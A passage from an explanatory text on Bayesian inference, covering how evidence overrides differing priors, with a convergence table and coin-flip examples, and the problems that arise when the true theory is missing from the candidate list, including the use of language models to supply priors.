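A common defence of imperfect priors is that evidence eventually overrides them. If the true theory has positive prior probability and its rivals predict different results, the Bayes factor in its favour tends to grow exponentially with the number of independent experiments. The prior's contribution to the log odds is fixed, so enough evidence will outweigh it. On this view, a prior only needs to give every theory some positive probability. A description-length prior does so for every theory its language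 can express.

The table shows how theory C's two priors converge when each experiment favours it by a factor of 4.

| Experiments | Probability from a prior of 0.20 | Probability from a prior of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 39% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 91% |

The gap between the two probabilities is small after six experiments but still decisive after two, and funding may end before there is enough evidence to narrow it.

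How quickly different priors lead to similar results also depends on what one measures. Falck and colleagues note that, after 50 coin flips, replacing a uniform prior with one with a mean of about 8% heads changed the reference intervals for their martingale test by only about 0.0001. The predictions converge more slowly. If 25 of the 50 flips were heads, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip would be 50% under the uniform prior and 42% under the other. After 250 heads in 500 flips, the 42% would rise to 49%.

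Convergence also requires evidence to accumulate. A model with a memory as short as the tuned Llama's never retains more than about two flips' worth of evidence, so a thousand more flips would not make its estimate more precise. This is another reason to do the updating outside the model. If two theories predict the same results in every feasible experiment, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics do, every Bayes factor between them is 1, so the prior odds never change.

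#### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory is not among the candidates, more evidence can make a Bayesian more confident in a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands on heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A fair coin can easily give 55 heads in 100 flips, which turns even odds into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the 60% theory. With 45 heads, the odds would be about 58 to 1 against it. Both theories are equally wrong, yet longer runs tend to produce more extreme odds for one or the other.

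Adding a "none of these theories" category addresses part of the problem by reserving some probability for theories not on the list. Language models may give this category too little probability, since the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested chose "none of the above" too rarely. Even a well-chosen probability is hard to update, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of these theories" makes no definite prediction. The user therefore has to choose a likelihood for the category, and that choice can determine whether its probability soon falls to almost zero or rises above that of every specific theory.

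Scientists usually deal with this by adding new theories when the old ones fit badly. Filbry and colleagues did something similar in an animal-guessing game, where no list could include every possible animal. Their system dropped candidates and added new ones in each round, which they acknowledge departs from strict Bayesian updating. When a language model supplies the prior for a theory that someone added to explain existing data, we also risk counting those data twice, as discussed earlier.
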